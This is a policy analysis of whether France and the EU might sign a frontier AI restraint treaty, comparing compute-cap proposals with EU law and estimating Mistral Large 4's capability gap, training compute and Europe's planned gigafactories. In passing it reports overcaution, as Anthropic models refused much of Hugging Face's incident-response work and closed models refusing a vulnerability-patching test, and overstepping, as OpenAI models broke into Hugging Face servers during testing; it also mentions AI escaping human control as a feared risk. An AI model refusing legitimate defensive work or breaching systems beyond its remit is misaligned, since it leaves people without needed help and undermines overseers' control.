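# France and the European Union as candidates for frontier AI restraint

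## What a frontier AI agreement would ask of Europe

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Most companies that build them are in the United States and China. Some researchers fear that much more capable AI could escape human control, help terrorists build weapons or set off a war between great powers. They want states to join a restraint agreement, a treaty whose members limit or give up the development of frontier models.

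The European Union has 27 member states, a single market and shared laws covering much of economic life, including AI. France, a member state, also has nuclear weapons, a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council and a company, Mistral, that trains its own large models. Whether either would sign a restraint agreement depends heavily on which agreement is proposed. Some proposals would hold every state to the same limit. Others would stop most states while a few continue. Under another, Europe and its partners would stop first and then try to force the United States and China to follow.

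### Why the proposals count compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and its later GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much. Training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year, according to *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025).

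A limit on what a model can do would address governments' worries more directly than a limit on the computing power used to train it, but it would be harder to apply in time. Nobody can say with confidence what a new model will be able to do until it has been trained, and by then others can steal it, but a developer knows beforehand how many chips a training run will use and for how long. Frontier runs are also hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips from a narrow supply chain. Belfield finds only one to three companies at many steps of that chain. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

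Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability because algorithms improve. Negele and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore treats a compute cap as slowing AI development rather than pausing it. To keep capabilities from rising, a treaty has to lower the cap over time or restrict research too, and research restrictions reach well beyond the few companies that train frontier models.

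### The nuclear bargain

Many of these proposals borrow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They keep their weapons and promise not to give them to anyone or help others make them. Every other party forgoes nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty offers these parties civil nuclear technology and a promise by the five to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea left and built nuclear weapons.

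### A universal cap

A universal cap sets the same limit for every state, including the United States and China. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained a draft text for a worldwide moratorium. The fullest proposal for such a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which considers catastrophe the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, which contains a complete treaty text with commentary.

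The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, the ceiling is 10^23 FLOP. All training of models that predate the treaty counts as post-training, to limit how far anyone can develop old models whose parameters are already public. Runs under these ceilings but above 10^22 FLOP need advance approval. The developer must give the treaty's technical staff a compute estimate and access to its code and training data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The technical staff can grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

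These ceilings are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit. By 2025, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft.

A separate rule would require any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in total in 2025. States would have 120 days to find their clusters and move them into such facilities. The 16-chip threshold fits the training limits. Running well, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, two years to reach 10^24, and about forty years to complete GPT-4's training. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to one that a well-funded university laboratory owns, so in Europe universities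 as well as companies would have to declare their clusters. The research rules would also apply to universities. MIRI wants to make it illegal for people and firms in member states to fund, teach or publish banned research anywhere in the world.

The limits are the same for everyone, but the draft puts them under an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. Each can veto changes to the thresholds. A French laboratory that wanted to train a modest model at 5 × 10^22 FLOP would need the consent of an American and a Chinese official present in its data centre, under rules on which France had no vote. Scher and colleagues allow further council members, including states with particular leverage over AI development. They also concede that the permanent members of the Security Council will join only if the agreement suits their national interests.

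*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same compute thresholds but proposes a quite different council. The council would have 15 seats, five of them reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would decide most matters by majority. France would have a guaranteed seat, while Germany would have to be elected. For anyone drafting an offer to Paris, that guarantee may matter more than the exact compute thresholds.

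The proposals differ on how long the cap would last. Scher and colleagues would keep the halt until researchers know how to make such systems safe, potentially for decades. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and help to neutralise its own clusters in the meantime. Finke, who assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, prefers four months' notice and a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the limit. There is little precedent, since none of the arms-control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey specifies when the whole treaty has achieved its purpose and lapses.

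MIRI expects that countries in the agreement would deny AI chips and the machines to make them to any country that refused to join, and would ban imports of its AI services. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing clusters for permitted uses.

### A tiered regime

Under a tiered regime, a few states could build frontier models and the others would be asked not to. The NPT has the same structure for nuclear weapons. This would be awkward for France, which is a recognized nuclear-weapon state under the NPT but would probably be among the states asked not to build frontier models.

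Belfield's scheme, written in September 2024, is one way such a regime might come about in steps. States would regulate their own developers according to the compute they use, and an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would check those national rules. A Secure Chips Agreement would then allow only states with certified rules to import the most advanced chips. Any state that meets the standard could take part in these steps on equal terms. The last step creates the tiers. A partnership of governments and companies, led by the United States and open to its allies, would carry out frontier training runs and in time absorb the remaining projects. A European state could then help build frontier models only within that American-led project. Belfield argues that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than rival ones run by large technology companies or single governments.

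Whether the bargain is tolerable for states in the lower tier depends on what they receive in exchange. The NPT offered civil nuclear technology. The equivalent for AI would be guaranteed access, a binding promise that states which do not build frontier models may use those of others. Without it, Europe would rely on US frontier models on terms that Washington could change. The AI bargain is also harder to accept than the nuclear one, because a country can run its hospitals and factories with the best technology available without having the bomb, but they may fall behind if it is cut off from frontier models.

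*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes an extreme case of this dependence. In a "Vassal's Wager", a middle power allies itself with a superpower in the hope that the superpower reaches superintelligence first. Even if the superpower succeeds and keeps control of its AI, the ally has no recourse against anything the superpower then decides to do. That conclusion depends on AI automating AI research, and the paper's predictions are much less definite if progress levels off earlier.

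### A coalition of middle powers

Middle powers are states that have significant influence in AI but lack the means to lead the field. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes France, Germany and the EU among its twenty. The case for a coalition of such states starts from the fact that a universal cap would require the United States and China to join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will is missing in both countries, and Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that President Donald Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax".

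The most developed proposal of this kind would have middle powers sign a binding agreement without waiting for either. Members would accept limits and inspections, which could follow the MIRI draft's articles on training, chips and research. They would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a non-member pursued more dangerous research, all members would tighten the penalties together, from targeted sanctions to broad embargoes to full economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, members could treat such research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

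The agreement would take effect only once its signatories represent at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of world population, so that early signatories don't have to confront a superpower before the group has any leverage. A European-led group would find the population condition harder to meet. The EU has about a sixth of world GDP at market prices, and together with Japan it would roughly meet the economic condition. But it has only 5 or 6% of the world's people. Even with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, the group would have less than half the required population. In practice, it would need India or many other populous countries.

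The agreement also needs members that hold firm under pressure. The United States could threaten or reward them one at a time, and the first version of the proposal has no developed answer to this. Heavy penalties for defecting might help. Much would depend on whether the members' leaders really believed that superintelligence in American or Chinese hands would be a disaster for their countries.

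Existing efforts are far milder. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a Finnish-Norwegian initiative dated 21 September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The call sets no ceiling on compute or capability.

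### What EU law already requires

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws and enforces the AI Act of 2024 for the largest AI models. The Act applies directly in every member state. According to the Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can change that threshold as technology develops. The Act treats models with such capabilities as posing systemic risk. Their developers must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the models safe and secure. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these duties also apply to open-source models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market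 access* (Stan, 2026).

None of this caps anything. A developer that meets its obligations may train as large a model in Europe as it can afford.

| Training compute | MIRI draft | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | No threshold |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training | Commission's marker for a general-purpose model |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | No further threshold |
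| Above 10^25 FLOP | Same ban | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, with extra safety duties |

### One training run under three agreements

Suppose a French company plans to train a new model near Paris with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Present EU law allows this, and the run is too small to trigger the presumption of high-impact capabilities.

Under a universal cap on MIRI's terms, France has to forbid the run. The same rule stops every larger run in California and China, so France gives up a model but gains some assurance that nobody else is pulling ahead. Under a strict tiered regime, France forbids the run while much larger American ones continue, and the company's customers buy from American suppliers. France's answer then depends on guaranteed access and how much it trusts that guarantee. In a middle-power coalition that has reached its trigger, France forbids the run and restricts imports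 of American AI services, while the American and Chinese runs continue at least for a while. French firms would then lose the domestic model and, to some extent, the foreign substitute.

A French government could accept the universal cap and refuse the other two agreements without contradicting itself. Or it might object to American and Chinese inspectors and prefer a coalition it had helped to found. So a minister's support for "international control of AI" is weak evidence until it is clear which of these agreements the minister means.

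Judging Europe's answer starts with what it would give up, both in the models it has now and in the computing capacity it plans to build. The next questions are who owns its AI laboratories and who has the legal power to sign. The record of past conduct comes third: what France and the EU have said and signed on AI, how they behaved in the talks on autonomous weapons, how France has dealt with unequal nuclear agreements, and what it is doing with military AI. Europe's leverage through ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, and its willingness to accept junior status come last. Drafting and testing an offer requires all of this first.

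## Measuring what Europe would give up

The EU's most capable AI model is Mistral Large 4, which the Paris company Mistral previewed on 6 October 2026 and released in full on 29 October. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. How much Europe would give up under a restraint agreement today depends on how far Large 4 is from the frontier and how much compute Mistral used to train it. The capability gap shows negotiators how old Europe's technology is, and the training compute determines whether a given cap would have allowed the model at all.

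### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

Developers test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. No single benchmark is useful for long, because models soon score near 100% and it can no longer measure further progress. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, addresses this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability together, using results from models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, so success on hard benchmarks counts for more.

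The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a ten-point difference should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When the index was new, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete.

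In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found, using scores up to August 2026, that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since then. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now holds the record at 174, up from the 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

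### Estimating a score for Large 4

Epoch AI's September dataset predates Large 4. The last Mistral model in it is Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, which scores 142.5. The best substitute for an Epoch score for Large 4 is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. On the firm's *Mistral* page, Large 4 scores 26 and Medium 3.5 scores 5. The firm gives GPT-6 Astra 57 at the model's highest setting.

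Medium 3.5 and GPT-6 Astra have scores on both indices, so they can be used to estimate Large 4's ECI score. Large 4 is about 40% of the way from Medium 3.5 to Astra on the Intelligence Index, and the same position on the ECI would be about 153. This estimate is rough because the relationship between the two scales may not be linear, and because Artificial Analysis revises its index so often that the 57 may come from a different version than the 26. Astra scored 53 on version 4.3 in September, but using that figure would raise the estimate by only one point.

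Comparison with similar models gives a slightly higher figure. Mistral reports that the preview beat two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (ECI 155) and Qwen3.8 Max (ECI 156), on a combined coding index. But Mistral chose which results to publish, and coding is one of Large 4's strengths. A range of 153 to 157 seems fair, with 155 as a working figure.

### Converting points to months

Large 4 scores 155, 19 points below the record. At 14 points a year, that gap is about 16 months of progress, with a range of 15 to 18 months. If the old relation between score and task length still held, Claude Fable 5.2 could complete tasks about fourteen times as long as Large 4 can.

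The gap is smaller when measured from the date the frontier first reached Large 4's level. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed 155 in December 2025, ten months before the Large 4 preview. The two estimates differ because Claude Fable 5.2 is six points above the trend, which would have put the frontier at about 168 in mid-November. Six points is equivalent to five months of progress at the trend rate. Europe's best model therefore matches what the frontier had achieved ten months earlier, but Europe still needs 16 months of progress at the trend rate to reach the present record.

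The same comparison for earlier Mistral models shows how the lag has changed.

| Mistral model | Release | ECI | Points behind the frontier at release | When the frontier first reached that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.5 | 2.5 | April 2024 | 3 to 4 months |
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | 135.3 | 12 | September 2024 | 8 months |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | 19 | December 2024 | 16 months |
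| Large 4 | October 2026 | about 155 (estimate) | 14 | December 2025 | 10 months |

Mistral was close to the frontier in mid-2024, fell steadily behind for nearly two years and then recovered part of the loss. Some of the recovery comes from comparing a large model with two medium-sized ones. Five weeks after the preview, Claude Fable 5.2 widened the gap to its April level of 19 points.

The true gap is even larger, because these scores cover almost only released models and the leading US laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. Mistral probably has much less in reserve, since it released the preview of Large 4 before the model had finished training.

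### Mistral and the Chinese open-weight models

China matters to this comparison because its companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and European firms can use those models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on the ECI, according to Epoch AI. Until October, Mistral's models were far behind even the best open-weight models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, scores 157 on the ECI, 15 points more than Mistral's best model at that time.

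Large 4 closed most of this gap. Mistral reports that the preview scored 62% on DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, compared with 61% for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and 57% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, warns that the public DeepSWE leaderboard shows different results when it uses each model's best published configuration. Mistral also paid for a blind comparison in which professional annotators rated code from one to five. Large 4 averaged 3.74, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 3.60 and Kimi K3 at 3.59, but behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 4.22.

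The full release was better than the preview. It scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, level with GLM-5.3, according to Mistral's figures reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The preview did less well in independent testing of general ability. Artificial Analysis rated it about level with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and found that it cost over four times as much per task as open models of similar intelligence.

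Mistral has roughly caught up with the best Chinese open-weight models in coding and is probably a little behind them overall. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may understate the gap between open-weight models such as these and closed ones, because there is some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to benchmarks.

### Estimating the training compute

Mistral has not published a compute figure, but one can be estimated from the hardware. Training compute is the number of chips, times the operations per second each chip can perform, times the share of that speed achieved in practice (the utilisation), times the length of the run in seconds.

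Franzen gives 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs and a run of roughly two months, or 5.2 million seconds. Each GPU can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 40% of the peak:

- at 30%: 4,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 5.2 × 10^6 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP
- at 40%: 4,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 5.2 × 10^6 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Using Mistral's own figure of 3,800 GPUs would lower both results by 5%. A larger uncertainty is whether each of those units contains one GPU or two. Deutscher (2026), in *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap*, writes that each combines two Blackwell GPUs with a central processor, which would nearly double the estimate. The electricity supply suggests that the lower count is right. Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Nolan that the company had used a 10-megawatt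 cluster in France. Nvidia's standard rack of 72 Grace Blackwell GPUs draws around 120 kilowatts, so 3,800 GPUs need about 6 megawatts before cooling, while 7,600 would need nearly 13. Training partly at 8-bit precision, at which the chips run up to twice as fast, could still raise the estimate.

A second method estimates compute from the amount of training data. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Large 4 has a trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion at a time, so each token requires about 6 × 49 billion, or 2.9 × 10^11 FLOP. Mistral has not published the number of tokens, but the hardware estimate implies between 54 and 71 trillion, well above the 36 trillion Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025. With 36 trillion tokens, Large 4 would have needed 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

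The hardware estimate may be too high because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the approaches that worked. According to Deutscher, Large 4's attempts produced 33 billion tokens a day, and Mistral trained on just under half of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six, so the two steps together used only 8 × 10^21 FLOP a day. The hardware estimate assumes nearly forty times as much. If the two months included a long stretch of reinforcement learning, the total was well below 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A range of 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore safer, and the true figure could be somewhat lower.

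### The same model under different caps

A strict cap of 10^24 FLOP, like the one MIRI proposes, would have forbidden Large 4. The model used ten to twenty times that amount, and the uncertainty in the estimate is far too small to bring it under the cap. To comply, Mistral would have had to stop training after about 3.4 trillion tokens. On the hardware estimate, its cluster would have reached the limit in three or four days.

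Europe would still have Large 4, but Mistral could not keep improving it for long either. MIRI's ceiling for further training of existing models is 10^23 FLOP. At the rate Deutscher reports, reinforcement learning would reach that ceiling in about two weeks. Mistral did three weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the full release alone, and Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41% in that time.

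Crossing the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP brings extra safety duties but no ban. Large 4 probably crosses it. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each training token, it does so if it was trained on more than 34 trillion tokens.

A cap at today's frontier would leave Mistral a great deal of room, though how much is uncertain because US companies don't publish their training compute. The highest estimate in Epoch AI's tables is 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative, and today's largest runs may well exceed it. Even a cap at 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be 25 to 50 times what Large 4 used. Mistral's 10-megawatt cluster would need at least four years to reach it. If Mistral instead expanded its training compute fivefold every year, the pace of the field as a whole, it would reach the cap in a little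 over two years.

| Limit | FLOP | Large 4 (1 to 2 × 10^25) | Cost to Europe now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cap (MIRI) | 10^24 | 10 to 20 times over | Its flagship model and any successor |
| AI Act threshold | 10^25 | At or above it | Safety duties only |
| Cap at the frontier | 5 × 10^26 or more | At least 25 times under | The ambition to lead |

A frontier cap might even help Mistral. Its American rivals could no longer pull ahead by using more compute, while Mistral could keep growing. Mistral would also benefit from better algorithms, which have already made a great difference. GPT-4 took about as much compute as Large 4 but scores 126 on the ECI, about 29 points lower. The American companies could make the same algorithmic progress, though.

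### Mensch's claim that Mistral will catch up

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, is far more confident than these figures suggest. He said on France Inter radio on 8 October 2026, two days after the preview, that the company was only a few months from catching up with the American giants. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) gives his reasons: Large 4 was a "technological leap", Mistral had trained it with far more compute than before, and it would become much better at mathematics in the coming months. Mistral had also just raised €3 billion.

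If "a few months" means six, the frontier would gain another 7 points in that time at its usual pace, so Mistral would have to gain 26. That is 52 points a year, nearly four times the frontier's rate.

Mistral has never come near that. Between Medium 3.5 in April and the full release of Large 4 in October, it gained about 12.5 points in six months, or 25 a year. If it kept up that pace and the frontier continued to gain 14 points a year, Mistral would catch up in about 21 months, in the summer of 2028. Even that estimate is generous, because part of the gain came from moving to a much larger model. Since Large 2 in July 2024, Mistral has averaged about 12 points a year, slightly less than the frontier, and at that rate it would never catch up.

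Narrower versions of the claim have better evidence. Deutscher notes that Large 4 slightly outperforms GPT-6 Astra on Dense200, a test of finding objects in images. Mistral also reports the highest score of any model, 82%, on a test of reproducing and then patching a real software vulnerability. Several leading closed models score near zero on that test because they refuse the task, so their scores are weak evidence of their ability. Deutscher places Large 4 well behind Astra on the most popular coding benchmarks.

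As a forecast about general capability, Mensch's claim is very unlikely to come true while the American companies keep going. It would be much more reasonable if they stopped, because with the frontier fixed at 174, Mistral would need nine months to catch up at its recent pace, or about a year and a half at its long-run average. A French government that believed Mensch should find a halt for the leaders attractive, provided that Mistral could continue. It would also expect a lot in return for stopping Mistral, since it would believe the company was only months from the frontier. Anyone negotiating with Paris has to deal with that belief, whether or not it is right.

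### Does Europe give up anything?

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, so a limit set at the frontier would forbid no model that an EU company has today. But a strict cap would stop Europe from training a successor to a model that banks and public bodies can use now. Even under a looser cap, Europe would give up several things of value.

One thing Europe would give up is the option to build a frontier model later. That option can be worth keeping even if Europe will probably never use it. Nolan recounts that in June 2026 a US export-control order forced Anthropic to close two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to users for almost three weeks. According to Stock, customers in regulated industries ask above all for business continuity because they fear such a cut-off. Stock was selling protection against cut-offs, but the June suspension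 shows that the risk is real. A laboratory ten months behind the frontier gives Europe something to fall back on if the next suspension lasts a year.

The value of Europe's option to build its own frontier model depends on the agreement. A universal cap would prevent American companies from building a much better model and then withholding it, so Europe would have less reason to want its own. Under a tiered regime, Europe would have more reason to want one but would have agreed not to build it. A cap at the frontier would leave most of the option intact for about the next two years.

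The option also depends on people who are hard to replace. Mistral's science team has grown from three researchers to roughly 300, according to the company. Its founders came from American employers, Mensch from Google DeepMind and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix from Meta. If a tiered regime stopped large training runs in Paris while they continued in California, many of the 300 would have reason to move there, and Europe could not easily rebuild the team if the treaty later collapsed. Fewer would have a reason to leave under a universal cap, because they could not do the same work anywhere else.

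Training large models also benefits firms that don't train their own. Mistral offers its customers the same training environment it used for Large 4, and plans to build a series of smaller, specialised models on top of it. Its training data covered more than 160 languages, including every official EU language, some of which foreign developers have little commercial reason to support well. European companies could keep many of these benefits by adapting Chinese open-weight models instead. Stock has questioned whether businesses can trust those models and suggested that export controls may one day affect them. Both concerns are plausible, though they come from a competitor.

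Open-weight release reduces what Europe would give up by signing a treaty, because nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Europe would still have Mistral's Large 4 after the treaty took effect. But a strict universal cap would end the supply of new open-weight models from China. Until October, Chinese open models were much better than anything Mistral had made, and European users have come to depend on them, so a count of European laboratories understates what Europe would lose. In July, OpenAI models broke into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during testing. Hugging Face's staff first tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but these refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

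Weights that nobody may improve would also lose value at very different speeds depending on the regime. Under a universal cap that worked, Large 4 would stay about as far behind the best American model as it is now. Under a tiered regime in which the American companies kept their present pace, a gap of 19 points would grow to about 61 in three years. That is roughly the gap between Mistral's first model, released in September 2023, and Claude Fable 5.2.

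## Europe's planned computing capacity

The EU wants up to seven computing sites, each with at least twelve times the power of the 10-megawatt cluster on which Mistral trained Large 4. Mistral plans to have 200 megawatts by the end of 2027. Construction of the EU's sites has not begun, so a restraint agreement signed now would mostly affect planned capacity. How much Europe would give up depends on whether the agreement limits training runs, limits the size of clusters or only opens clusters to inspectors.

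### The gigafactory programme

Private consortia would build the EU's planned computing sites, called AI gigafactories, with support from the EU and its member states. The programme's legal basis is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), adopted in January. The regulation defines a gigafactory as a facility that can handle very large AI models from development to large-scale inference (running trained models for users). Its preamble justifies the size of the sites by the needs of "the next generation of frontier AI models". A treaty that kept Europe from training such models would remove much of the programme's official purpose.

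The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers, opened the call for tenders on 30 July 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) provide for four medium-sized sites and three large ones. The specifications measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would deliver the same performance. A medium site must open with at least 25,000 and grow to 75,000, while a large one must open with 40,000 and grow to 100,000. JUPITER in Germany, the EU's most powerful AI computer, has about 24,000.

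The Commission offers up to €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). Half of the public money would come from the EU budget and half from member states. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the EU has committed only about €1 billion of its share so far. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which is still under negotiation.

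Eighteen member states have signed up for the EU's planned AI gigafactories. France is competing for a medium-sized site, along with the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland and Poland, while Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain want large ones. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* quotes a French promise to order €100 million of computing time for public administrations, including research and hospitals.

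Bids for the EU's AI gigafactories were due on 12 November, but the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids in October is weak evidence of low interest, since bidders for large public contracts usually wait until the last days. The reason for the next delay is more telling. Some member states had not finished budgeting their share, so a 5 November update to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027. Bidders for the large sites now have until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

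The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and expects construction to start that year. Each site must open within 18 months of the contract signing, so the first ones may not open until late 2028. Expansion to full size could take another year once the money for it is available.

### What the EU scaled down

The original plan, from April 2025, had fewer sites. Data Center Dynamics' *European Commission plans network of AI clusters across continent* reports that each would have around 100,000 "next-generation" chips.

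| | 2025 plan | 2026 tender |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Up to 5 | Up to 7 |
| Chips per site | About 100,000 next-generation chips | 75,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Chips at opening | No separate figure | 25,000 or 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Money | €20 billion through the InvestAI fund | €10 billion public, €20 billion private |

Whether the large sites have shrunk depends on which chips the 2025 plan meant by "next-generation". The tender rates Nvidia's newer GB300 at 4.55 H100s, which date from 2022, so about 22,000 GB300s would meet the requirement for a large site. If the plan meant 100,000 GB300-class chips, the EU has cut its large sites by more than three quarters. But the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* page described a gigafactory as four times as powerful as an AI factory, the EU's smaller type of AI computing centre. By that measure, the large sites have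 kept their size and the medium ones are a quarter smaller. The clearest reduction is in initial capacity, because a medium site can open with barely more computing power than JUPITER has today.

### How public bodies buy computing time

The regulation allowed the EU either to pay for part of the equipment or to promise to buy computing time, and the tender uses the second method. The consortium finances and builds the site. Once it opens, the EU and the participating states buy a share of its computing time over five years, at a price fixed in advance. The EU's payments cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the states must at least match them. If each contributes 17%, the public purchases equal only about a third of the equipment's cost, so each site needs many other customers.

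In the first contract for a medium site, half of the computing time that public bodies buy will be for ready-made services, such as access to models the operator already runs, and half for platforms on which researchers and companies develop, train and adapt models. At large sites, 40% will be for services and 60% for platforms. For exceptionally heavy jobs, such as training large foundation models, the operator must try to give the public buyers one undivided block of chips. The regulation also lets the EU give free computing time to European projects that build open frontier models.

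### Who may join a consortium

Each consortium needs a coordinator established in the EU and controlled by Europeans, and the site must be in a member state. Other members can come from many countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. Spain's consortium brings together the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing.

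American cloud companies can also be major customers. They may run their share of a site independently, and the services they sell from it do not have to meet the tender's sovereignty conditions. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*, a March 2026 letter, the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, had asked EuroHPC JU to exclude consortia dominated by American cloud companies and to give European users priority. The rule on coordinators partly met the first request. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the sites may need to rely commercially on the companies whose dominance they are supposed to reduce.

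### Mistral's own sites

Mistral is building faster than the EU. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million (€722 million) to buy 13,800 GB300 chips for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris (Laurent 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU*). The 44-megawatt site was due to open by the end of June. By the tender's measure, its chips equal about 63,000 H100s, two and a half times what a medium gigafactory needs when it opens.

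IO+'s *Why Mistral's $830M raise is a win for European autonomy* (2026) describes Mistral's next steps: a €1.2 billion data centre in Sweden, 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027, and a 1.4-gigawatt campus in France before 2030 with Nvidia and MGX, an Emirati investment fund. At the density of Bruyères-le-Châtel, 200 megawatts would power the equivalent of 285,000 H100s, more than the 220,000 that all seven gigafactories together need when they open.

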